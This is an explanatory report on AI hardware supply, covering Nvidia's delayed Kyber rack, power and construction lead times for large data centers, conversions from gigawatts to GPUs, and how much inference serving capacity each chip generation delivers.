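Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, is a much bigger change. It holds 144 GPU packages, twice as many as the NVL72, and Nvidia designed it for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. In March 2025, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood saw a prototype that drew 600 kilowatts, five times as much as a Blackwell rack, and needed a second cabinet for power and cooling.

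Kyber also replaces the cables between GPUs and switches with a rigid circuit board, the midplane. Compute trays plug into one side and switch trays into the other. A version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Manufacturers have to press three 26-layer boards into one 78-layer board of nearly a square metre, with gaps of at most 25 micrometres between the wires. As with a large processor die, the chance of a defect rises with area, and one broken connection can ruin an expensive part.

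In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis posted on X that problems manufacturing the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, describes the posts in detail. Nvidia had considered a temporary substitute, two NVL72 racks placed back to back and linked by copper, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the extra work of running it. A larger system, which would join eight racks with optical links, might also arrive late or only in small numbers.

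Nvidia denied the delay, telling Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact", but did not answer when asked whether that meant the original dates and hardware. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) contrasted the denial with continuing reports of trouble with the board. Suppliers in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber reports, as *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted.

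Later evidence does not settle whether Kyber is delayed. In November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the roadmap was on track, and Kerravala reported that the company still planned Rubin Ultra for 2027. Nvidia could meet that date without Kyber by selling Rubin Ultra in the older Oberon rack, as SemiAnalysis expects. Nearly all press accounts of a delay rely on SemiAnalysis, so they do not confirm one another. Still, SemiAnalysis named a specific, plausible manufacturing problem, while Nvidia answered in general terms. Forecasters should probably expect Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Kyber in 2028.

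A delay to Kyber would have little effect on the total computing power Nvidia ships, because wafers, packaging and memory limit that total. The main effect would be that only 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs could work as one machine, instead of 144. SemiAnalysis reportedly sees that as an opportunity for AMD and Google.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies in each package and kept the one with two, which has about half the performance. A forecast based on the original plan should therefore halve the computing power of each package, but not the total, because more of the smaller packages fit on each wafer.

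## Buildings and electric power

A finished rack needs a hall that can supply about 120 kilowatts to one cabinet and remove the same amount of heat. Three of the largest US sites took 8 to 17 months from clearing land to running their first chips, and waiting for a grid connection can add years before that. Sites also tend to open later than planned. In late 2025 Microsoft had chips it could not plug in, but through most of 2026 chips were probably still scarcer across the industry than places to put them.

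### What has to be ready

High-voltage lines bring electricity to a substation beside the data center, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, then distributes the power and cuts it off during a fault. Diesel generators provide backup power, and chillers or cooling towers release heat outdoors. Inside the hall, builders install power cables, coolant pipes and network links.

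The grid connection is often the slowest part. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains that the grid operator first simulates the new site's effect on the network at peak demand to find which lines and substations need upgrading. The developer then decides whether to pay for the upgrades, signs an agreement and waits for the utility to build them. Operators mostly handle requests in order of arrival and may have to repeat a study if an earlier project withdraws. In October 2025, data centers were requesting 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, more than its record demand of 85.9 gigawatts. Many requests are speculative, and some developers apply at several locations for the same project.

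In Northern Virginia, the wait for a power connection grew from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Estimates of the wait for large transformers vary. pv magazine USA (2026) reports up to four years for high-capacity units, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. Both can be right because the first figure is a worst case. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* found an average wait of 128 weeks in mid-2025, and the American Public Power Association cites a 2026 estimate from the same firm of 18 to 36 months for critical electrical equipment. Even OpenAI struggled to get transformers, and one of its managers told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

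The building itself typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

| What the site needs | Lead time | Source | Can on-site turbines or batteries shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | Cleanview | Yes, turbines can run the site in the meantime |
| Substation and large transformers | 1–2 years or more for transformers, 4 at worst | Rystad Energy, pv magazine USA | No, on-site plants need transformers too |
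| Switchgear | 44 weeks in mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie | No |
| Backup generators | No reliable general figure | – | Partly, if turbines or batteries also serve as backup |
| Cooling plant | No reliable general figure | – | No |
| Building | 12–18 months | Axios | No |
| Fitting out, from finished roof to first operation | About 5 months | Epoch AI | No |

Much of this work overlaps, so adding the times would overstate the total. The five months for fitting out, which includes installing the racks, is Epoch AI's working assumption. Some operators save time and money by installing less backup power. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have backup generators for only part of their peak demand.

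### Turbines and batteries

When xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened its first data center in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. As Works in Progress describes, the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for more grid power.

Buyers also have to wait for turbines. Lead times for the combined-cycle turbines used in large power stations reached seven years, so Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered the first ten in December 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a construction log compiled partly from satellite images, shows five in place by late September 2025 and a power plant that looked complete in March 2026, about 15 months after the order. Later buyers may wait longer, because lead times for these smaller turbines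 have since grown too.

An on-site plant also needs fuel and permits. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to another planned OpenAI site. A developer in New Jersey secured 400 megawatts of ship engines but could not get an air permit to run them.

Batteries only store electricity, so they cannot replace a grid connection for long. They can smooth the swings in demand when thousands of GPUs start or stop together. They could also power a site through the few hours a year when the grid is most heavily loaded, which might let it connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. Most US grid operators' rules give developers little reward for offering to do this, so for now batteries shorten the wait less than they could.

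### Converting gigawatts into GPUs

Companies often describe a site only by its power, and the number of chips this implies depends on the overheads. One method starts from the rack. If cooling and other losses add 20% to the power the racks use, a one-gigawatt site has about 833 megawatts left for racks:

1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 0.12 MW per rack ≈ 6,900 racks

With 72 GPUs in each, that is 500,000 GPUs.

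Epoch AI instead uses the rule that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Its figures for Abilene imply a rated power of about 1.2 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU. A one-gigawatt site would then support 500 megawatts of chips, or about 420,000 GPUs.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI divides the power overhead into three parts. CPUs, memory and other server parts bring the total to 1.53 times the power of the GPUs alone. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that total by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4, or by about 1.2 at efficient cloud companies such as Google and Amazon.

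| Method | Site power for each watt of GPU power | GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW racks plus 20% | 1.67 W | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI's "roughly twice" | 2 W | 420,000 |
| Epoch AI's three factors, efficient cloud company | 2.09 W | 400,000 |
| Epoch AI's three factors, other sites | 2.44 W | 340,000 |

The rack method gives the highest number because it leaves out the equipment outside the racks, assumes efficient cooling, and uses 120 kilowatts per rack, whereas Epoch AI's server factor implies a peak of about 132 kilowatts.

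Real sites support the lower numbers. Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 GPUs and 103 megawatts of IT power, which covers all the computing equipment but not the cooling. That comes to 148 kilowatts per 72 GPUs. At SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, the first 110,000 GPUs needed 210 megawatts, or 137 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, and Epoch AI thinks that figure leaves out the equipment outside the servers. So 340,000 to 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt is a better estimate than 500,000 for a site full of Blackwell chips.

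A forecaster also needs to know whether a company's gigawatt figure refers to total site power or IT power. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts is total site power, of which only 824 megawatts is IT power. At Abilene's ratio of GPUs to IT power, one gigawatt of IT power would support about 485,000 GPUs, close to the rack method's estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that companies have not consistently used either measure to report the capacities of OpenAI's sites.

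### Three sites from land clearing to operation

Epoch AI's construction logs give dates and capacities for Abilene, Colossus 2 and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. The logs for the last two sites are *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The capacities for late November 2026 come from a later Epoch AI summary.

| | Abilene | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
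|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing starts | May 2024 | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| First halls running | September 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| IT power at that point | 103 MW | 398 MW | 239 MW |
| IT power in early April 2026 | 206 MW | 910 MW | 490 MW |
| IT power in mid-June 2026 | 412 MW | 910 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power in late November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Main power sources | Gas turbines and grid | Grid | Gas turbines and batteries |

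Colossus 2 started fastest, in under eight months, but SpaceXAI was adding to an existing building. The other two took 16 to 17 months. Many of the New Carlisle dates are based on Epoch AI's rule that a building starts running about five months after its roof is finished, so they are not independent evidence for that rule. However, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there, which fits the first seven buildings.

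Abilene is one of the few large sites where installation time can be measured. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks there in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully running by late September. Installing 50,000 GPUs therefore took about three months, while Eli Lilly's far smaller system took four, so a larger site does not necessarily take longer to install.

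A building that looks finished may still be months from running. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, and in April Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Oracle then announced that only 200 megawatts was running, which is consistent with two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the other two to late May. Cleanview's estimate is later still, because Crusoe indicated that they were not yet online in June. Building permits had listed March as the completion date, so the two buildings were at least two months late. Even after the first buildings opened, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, according to Cleanview, which cites The Information.

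Cleanview concludes that the grid, not on-site turbines, powered the first gigawatt data center, because New Carlisle reached that size before Abilene. But New Carlisle started more than three months earlier, and the comparison counts time only from land clearing. Developers usually request a grid connection before then, so the comparison may leave out a long wait for power. Colossus 2, which ran mainly on turbines, went from land clearing to one gigawatt in 13 to 16 months, whereas New Carlisle took 25. Turbines can save time, but Abilene shows that they do not always do so.

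### Planned and actual dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites would pass one gigawatt of total power. The later dates in this table are based on total power calculated by multiplying Epoch AI's newer estimates of IT power by the cooling and other overheads it assumes for each type of site. The later date for Abilene is instead based on Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts of total power per building.

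| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Probably not reached by late November | More than 8 months |
| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Probably not reached by late November | More than 6 months |
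| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | About 4 months |

All five sites were late, even though Epoch AI made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead, when construction was well under way. The exact delays are uncertain. For the largest sites, Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be within three months of the actual dates about 80% of the time, so the delay at New Carlisle could be a measurement error. Its estimates of IT power can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, so the Microsoft and Meta sites might already have passed one gigawatt. But random errors would be unlikely to make all five sites look late.

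Larger samples also show frequent delays. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, and it expected delays at 30–50% of large sites due in 2026, Latitude Media reports. That range may be too low, because up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, and even a 12-month build started then would finish after the end of the year. The satellite analysis firm SynMax found possible delays at 40% of sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

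Companies also change their plans openly. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that in December 2025 Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's sites from 2027 to 2028. Adding two to four months to the published date is reasonable for a site under construction, but a site that has only been announced could easily slip by a year.

### Whether chips have waited for power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". According to TechRadar, he said the problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, rather than the supply of chips. Microsoft would have had little reason to invent this, since idle chips are expensive and embarrassing. But the remark does not show how many chips were waiting or for how long, and no other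 large cloud company seems to have admitted to a similar problem in 2026.

Spending on private power plants is further evidence that electricity was scarce. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a building with power and cooling but no chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive put his company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. The computing hardware costs about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, by Epoch AI's estimates. If it lasts five years, it loses about $430 million in value each month, so the extra cost of on-site power equals roughly 19 to 24 months of lost value. Paying that much makes sense only if a company expects a very long wait for the grid or expects to earn far more from the chips than they lose in value.

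Those same costs give companies a strong reason to have buildings ready before the chips arrive. An empty hall wastes less than half as much capital as a hall's worth of idle chips. Consistent with this, cloud companies reportedly told TSMC in January 2026 that they had planned their power years ahead and were waiting for chips.

Chip buyers have also behaved as if chips were scarce. Nvidia's sales kept rising through October 2026, and memory makers' customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Some buyers may have been stockpiling because they feared a shortage, but few would keep doing so for a year while their unused chips lost value every month. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026, which described its Trainium2 chip as "largely sold out". This is weaker evidence, because Amazon mostly rents out Trainium as a cloud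 service, which could also sell out because of a shortage of data halls.

Totals of power and chips can't settle the question yet. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, but it calculated this from chip sales, so the figure doesn't show that this much power was available. Its database of data centers covers only about 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the chips missing from the database are probably running in smaller or undiscovered sites.

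A rough comparison for 2026 gives only weak evidence that power was scarcer than chips. UBS expected Nvidia to produce 7.4 million GPUs that year. At 340,000 to 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, they would need about 18 to 22 gigawatts, more than the 16 gigawatts that Sightline found in all the large projects planned for 2026, many of them late. If those projects were the only places to put new chips, millions of GPUs would have been idle by the end of the year. A surplus that large would be hard to hide and would almost certainly have reduced orders. Sightline's list probably leaves out many smaller sites and spare room in existing halls. Some of the GPUs made late in the year will also not need power until 2027.

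A shortage of data center halls can badly delay one company without greatly reducing the world's working capacity, because chip suppliers can sell to another buyer whose hall is ready. Chips were therefore probably the tighter limit on the global total in 2026, while power and buildings often determined which companies could use them and when. Power and buildings could become the tighter limit in 2027 or 2028 if chip production grows faster than construction. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas power a year, for all uses, in 2026 and 2027.

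### When new racks do not fit old halls

A data center can have plenty of spare power and still be unable to run the newest chips. An older hall with 20 megawatts of IT power might divide it among about 1,300 rack positions of 15 kilowatts each. The same power could run 167 Blackwell racks holding 12,000 GPUs, but the cables and cold air at each position can support only 15 kilowatts, about an eighth of what one of these racks needs. The operator can't spread one rack's GPUs across eight positions either, because the copper links between them are too short.

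To convert the hall, the operator has to install coolant pipes, pumps and heavier power cables, and often new outdoor cooling equipment. It can keep the grid connection and substation, which usually take longest to obtain. A conversion may therefore be quicker than a new site, but the hall produces nothing while it is closed, so many operators will probably leave older chips running in such halls until the chips are worth little.

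Meta abandoned its older type of hall as liquid-cooled GPUs arrived and began putting up tent-like structures that it aimed to build in six months, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an analyst interview. Microsoft has tried to limit the risk through its purchases. Nadella said he did not want to buy too much of any single GPU generation, a concern that Wccftech connects to Nvidia's changing rack designs.

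Even new buildings can become outdated. New Carlisle cools its Trainium2 chips with outside air, and Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Halls built for Blackwell should adapt more easily to Vera Rubin, which uses the same basic rack. Kyber will be harder to accommodate. At the prototype's 600 kilowatts per rack, the 20-megawatt hall could power only about 33 Kyber racks, and each would need much heavier cables and more cooling than a Blackwell rack.

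## How much serving capacity an installed chip provides

Once a rack has power and cooling, the number of users it can serve depends on much more than its H100-equivalents. A GB300 GPU does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it can probably run well over ten times as many AI agents because it has more memory, reads that memory faster and exchanges data with more GPUs. Software improvements often double a chip's output in the months after it goes into service. Labs also use only some of their accelerators, perhaps half, to serve users.

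### Prefill and decode

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and store the results in the KV cache, the record of the conversation so far. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. The chips read the model's weights from memory once and use them for thousands of prompt tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, usually limits decode. For every new token, the chips read the weights and the user's stored context again, but do little arithmetic with each number.

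Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long both stages take for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a GB200 NVL72 rack. At the rack's peak speeds, the arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about one millisecond. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes at least 868 milliseconds, because the rack has to read 500 GB of weights once for each token.

Batching makes decode efficient, because each extra user adds only their own stored context to the data the rack must read. In the same model, writing 1,000 tokens for each of *B* users takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. Going from one user to 100 lengthens the wait by only 6%, and the rack produces 100 times as much text.

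The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, so operators often use them to start processing the next users' prompts. With this overlap, the rack's output keeps rising up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches that limit at 130 users. Some operators instead run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs.

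### A simplified example

A smaller model on a single chip shows why memory size matters so much. Suppose the weights take up 40 GB, each user's stored context takes up 2 GB, and the chip reads all of this once to give every user one more token. Then

total tokens per second = users × bandwidth ÷ (weights + users × context per user)

In the table, each chip serves as many users at once as its memory can hold. The newer chips' specifications come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, except the B300's bandwidth, which comes from Epoch AI.

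| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Users | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 20 | 840 | 42 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 50 | 1,700 | 34 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 70 | 3,100 | 44 |
| B300 | 268 GB usable | 8 TB/s | 114 | 3,400 | 30 |

The B200 produces 3.7 times as much output as the H100, although its bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. Its memory is 2.25 times as large, but the weights take up 40 GB on either chip, so the B200 has 140 GB left for users instead of 40 GB, or 3.5 times as much. Each time it reads the weights, it therefore serves 70 users instead of 20.

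The H200 produces twice as much output as the H100, even though both chips count as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has much more memory than the B200 but reads it no faster, so filling it by serving more users at once raises total output by only 9% and slows each user's output by a third. An operator would probably use the extra memory for longer conversations.

Operators usually have to promise a minimum speed, which limits how many users they can put on a chip. The same formula gives the highest total output at each speed:

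| Minimum speed for each user | H100 total | B200 total | B200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens per second | 840 | 3,100 | 3.7 times |
| 60 tokens per second | 430 | 2,800 | 6.4 times |
| 75 tokens per second | 150 | 2,500 | 16 times |
| 100 tokens per second | None | 2,000 | No limit |

At 100 tokens per second for each user, an H100 would have 10 milliseconds to produce each token, but it needs 12 milliseconds just to read the weights, so it can't serve even one user at that speed. The ratio between two chips' serving capacities can therefore take almost any value, depending on the speed required, which is one reason published comparisons between generations differ so widely.

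Real systems show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Vera Rubin from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per user, and 90% of answers began within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536, it produced about 49,000 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 and the wait for the first token reached nine seconds, which few people would accept in a chat product.

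The simplified example ignores prefill, so it overstates output when prompts are long. It assumes that chips reach their advertised bandwidth, but when Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 test runs, the best fit used 30% of peak bandwidth and 65% of peak arithmetic speed, plus a delay of five milliseconds per token. It also leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging data when a large model runs on many of them, and the fact that most large models use only some of their weights for each token.

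In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

Context length can matter more than any of these. Epoch AI estimated how much text a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce on all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, assuming they were all in 72-GPU racks. Increasing the prompt length 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cut the estimated output 40-fold, from 20 billion to 500 million tokens per second.

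Agents often work with prompts that long, but most of each prompt repeats earlier steps. If the system still has that context stored, it can skip prefill for the repeated part. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s running 512 coding sessions. When the server kept contexts only in GPU memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier processing. Adding a shared storage tier raised output by a factor of 3.7, Nexithon Technologies reports.

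### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that scores chips on modelled agentic work. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares chips on memory and the links between them, as well as the usual measure of arithmetic speed. The index holds the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of a GB300's. Epoch AI built it because serving capacity can increase much more than arithmetic speed, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

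According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times the agentic capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. The index also rates each GPU in a GB300 NVL72 at about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Both use the same Blackwell Ultra silicon, so most of that gain comes from linking 72 GPUs instead of eight.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. It is the source of the growth figures given earlier, 4.6 times for agentic capacity and 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The increase was far below tenfold because the earlier total already included many Blackwell chips and the later total still included Hoppers.

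If these scores are roughly right, a new generation reaches half of serving capacity much sooner than it reaches half of the installed computing power. In the earlier calculation, a generation that replaced the old one in all shipments on a single day took nine months to reach half of the installed computing power. If the GB300 had replaced the H100 this way, it would have reached half of the agentic capacity in under six weeks, when it made up only 9% of the computing power. The first Blackwell products came between the two, so the change was more gradual.

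The index models one kind of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agent workloads vary widely in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory, so a different mix of tasks would give different scores. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that serving capacity for one fixed model was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, the same rate it then gave for computing power. The extra growth in the November figure therefore depends on the workload and the method. Like the sales estimates behind it, the index total includes chips that were not yet running.

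### Measurements from AgentX and AgentPerf

Two public benchmarks test real systems by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis runs AgentX, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra introduced in *AgentX* (2026) and which uses sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published recordings omit the prompts and code but keep their lengths, their timing and the amount of repeated text. The other, AgentPerf, comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which described it in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026).

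| | AgentX | AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded work | 393 Claude Code sessions from SemiAnalysis staff | Agents fixing problems in public code repositories |
| Input per request | Median of 88,000 tokens in the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests | Mean of about 27,000 tokens |
| Longest context | 1 million tokens | About 131,000 tokens |
| Required speed for each agent | None; the results cover a range of speeds | 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
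| Main result | Output and cost at each speed | Most agents a system can serve at the required speed |

AgentPerf also limits the wait for the first token, to ten seconds at the slowest speed and three at the fastest. The test keeps adding agents until the system misses one of its targets.

The next table compares chip generations. The AgentPerf results come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, and the AgentX results come from SemiAnalysis. The result from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' older benchmark, comes from an Nvidia post, as does a Vera Rubin measurement in Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf Endpoints, and those for Vera Rubin are provisional.

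| Generations | Measure | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to GB300 | Agents per GPU, AgentPerf | 41 times | Wccftech |
| H200 to GB300 | Agents per megawatt of GPU power, AgentPerf | 24 times | Wccftech |
| Hopper to GB300 | Output per megawatt at fast response speeds, InferenceX | Up to 50 times | NVIDIA |
| H100 to B300 | Output per dollar, AgentX, Qwen3.5 model | 12 times | Quilici and colleagues |
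| GB200 to GB300 | Tokens per GPU, AgentX, GLM 5.3 model | 1.2 times | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Output per megawatt, agentic coding | Up to 30 times | Koparkar |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | Output per kilowatt, MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 model | 11 times | NVIDIA |

The move from Hopper to Blackwell brought gains of 12 times or more on every measure, which supports the rough size of Epoch AI's estimate. The gain from the GB200 to the GB300 was much smaller because both chips belong to the same generation.

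AgentPerf's largest ratio, 57.5 agents on a GB300 to 1.4 on an H200, probably overstates the difference between the chips. Nvidia tuned the GB300's software itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautioned that the H200's results might have more room to improve.

Memory explains part of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 800 GB at four bits each. An eight-GPU H200 server holding one copy of the weights would have about 41 GB per GPU left for users' contexts, while a GB300 rack holding one copy would have about 276 GB.

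AgentX shows the same effect within Blackwell. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 server could keep 43 million tokens of context in GPU memory, almost twice as many as a B200 server, although it has only about 50% more memory. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server already had 91% of the context it needed in GPU memory. The B200 server had 73% with about half as many sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower CPU memory. Even so, the two servers performed about equally well for their cost.

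AgentPerf's figures per megawatt also need converting before anyone applies them to a data center. The GB300's 61,400 agents per megawatt counts only the power that the GPUs draw. At the earlier estimate of 340,000 to 400,000 Blackwell GPUs per gigawatt of site power, a megawatt of site power would support about 20,000 to 23,000 agents, roughly a third of the published figure.

Vera Rubin's lead over GB300 depends heavily on the required speed. At a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, NVIDIA reports that 32 Rubin GPUs can serve 1,024 simultaneous Kimi K3 requests, while 48 GB300 GPUs can serve only 48. The GB300 system was apparently running near its top speed for that model, like the H100 at 75 tokens per second in the simplified example, so the gap would probably shrink at lower speeds.

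Each Rubin GPU produced 28 times as much output as a GB300, but only 11 times as much per kilowatt. The power figures work out to about 3.2 kilowatts per Rubin GPU and 1.25 per GB300. An NVL72 rack draws more than 1.6 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU, so the Rubin and GB300 power figures may not cover the same equipment.

Other companies' chips can also lead on one measure and trail on another. In November 2026, Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on AgentX, but the GB300 started its answers sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

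### How software raises output after release

Software improvements kept raising Blackwell's output long after the first systems shipped in late 2024. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its output per GPU doubled at some speeds in SemiAnalysis tests, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that software alone produced a 2.7x gain on an MLPerf benchmark with the same Nvidia hardware.

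In July 2026, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* that software had quadrupled the GB200's performance per watt, though the figure may be partly or wholly for training. Four months later, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reported that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s at three times the peak output of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. The B200 had by then been shipping for almost two years. Maxwell's B200 results also beat every comparable published GB300 result for that model.

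These gains show that engineers were still finding large improvements in Blackwell's second year. Multiplying them together would be a mistake, because they come from different models, speeds and starting points.

Many of the improvements had little to do with arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues describe a serving program that prepared new code for nearly every conversation length it handled. Fixing this raised output by 27%. Keeping DeepSeek V4's contexts in CPU memory instead of recomputing them raised output by 82%.

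In one AgentX test, changing the order of work raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A fast system can give wrong answers. In another test, a fault put stored context in the wrong places, and the system retrieved only 2 of 128 facts from a long prompt. After engineers fixed the fault, which a speed test alone would have missed, it retrieved all 128.

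Engineers must repeat part of this work for each new model. Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-GPU B200 server, and B200s ran it badly until vLLM could combine speculative decoding with splitting the model across servers. AMD's MI355X could run it on short prompts on the day of release, but in the first week vLLM was unusable on AMD's chips for long agent sessions. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports a case in which changing only the software raised output 19-fold on equivalent chips. The gain was probably that large because the slower software was so poor.

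If a rack's output doubles steadily over its first four months, it averages three-quarters of its later rate during that time, so the operator loses as much output as if it had switched on a fully tuned rack one month late. A slower start or a longer period of tuning would increase the loss. Vera Rubin was still in its first months of service in late 2026, so it will probably perform better than its early results.

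### What share of a lab's chips serves users

An AI lab also needs accelerators for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers every use, not just serving.

Across the industry, inference made up 47% of AI workloads in July 2026, well ahead of training, according to data cited by Forkast. Inference's share of chips may differ from its share of workloads, and most organizations in such a count don't train frontier models. Labs also run inference for their own research. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model must produce many answers for the training program to score. Lab staff are heavy users too. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

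Token counts don't settle the question either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. By Epoch's capacity figures, the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could have handled all of this with 3% to 8% of their capacity, depending on prompt length. Labs must be using a far larger share of their chips, because many serve larger models, promise faster answers and keep spare capacity for busy hours.

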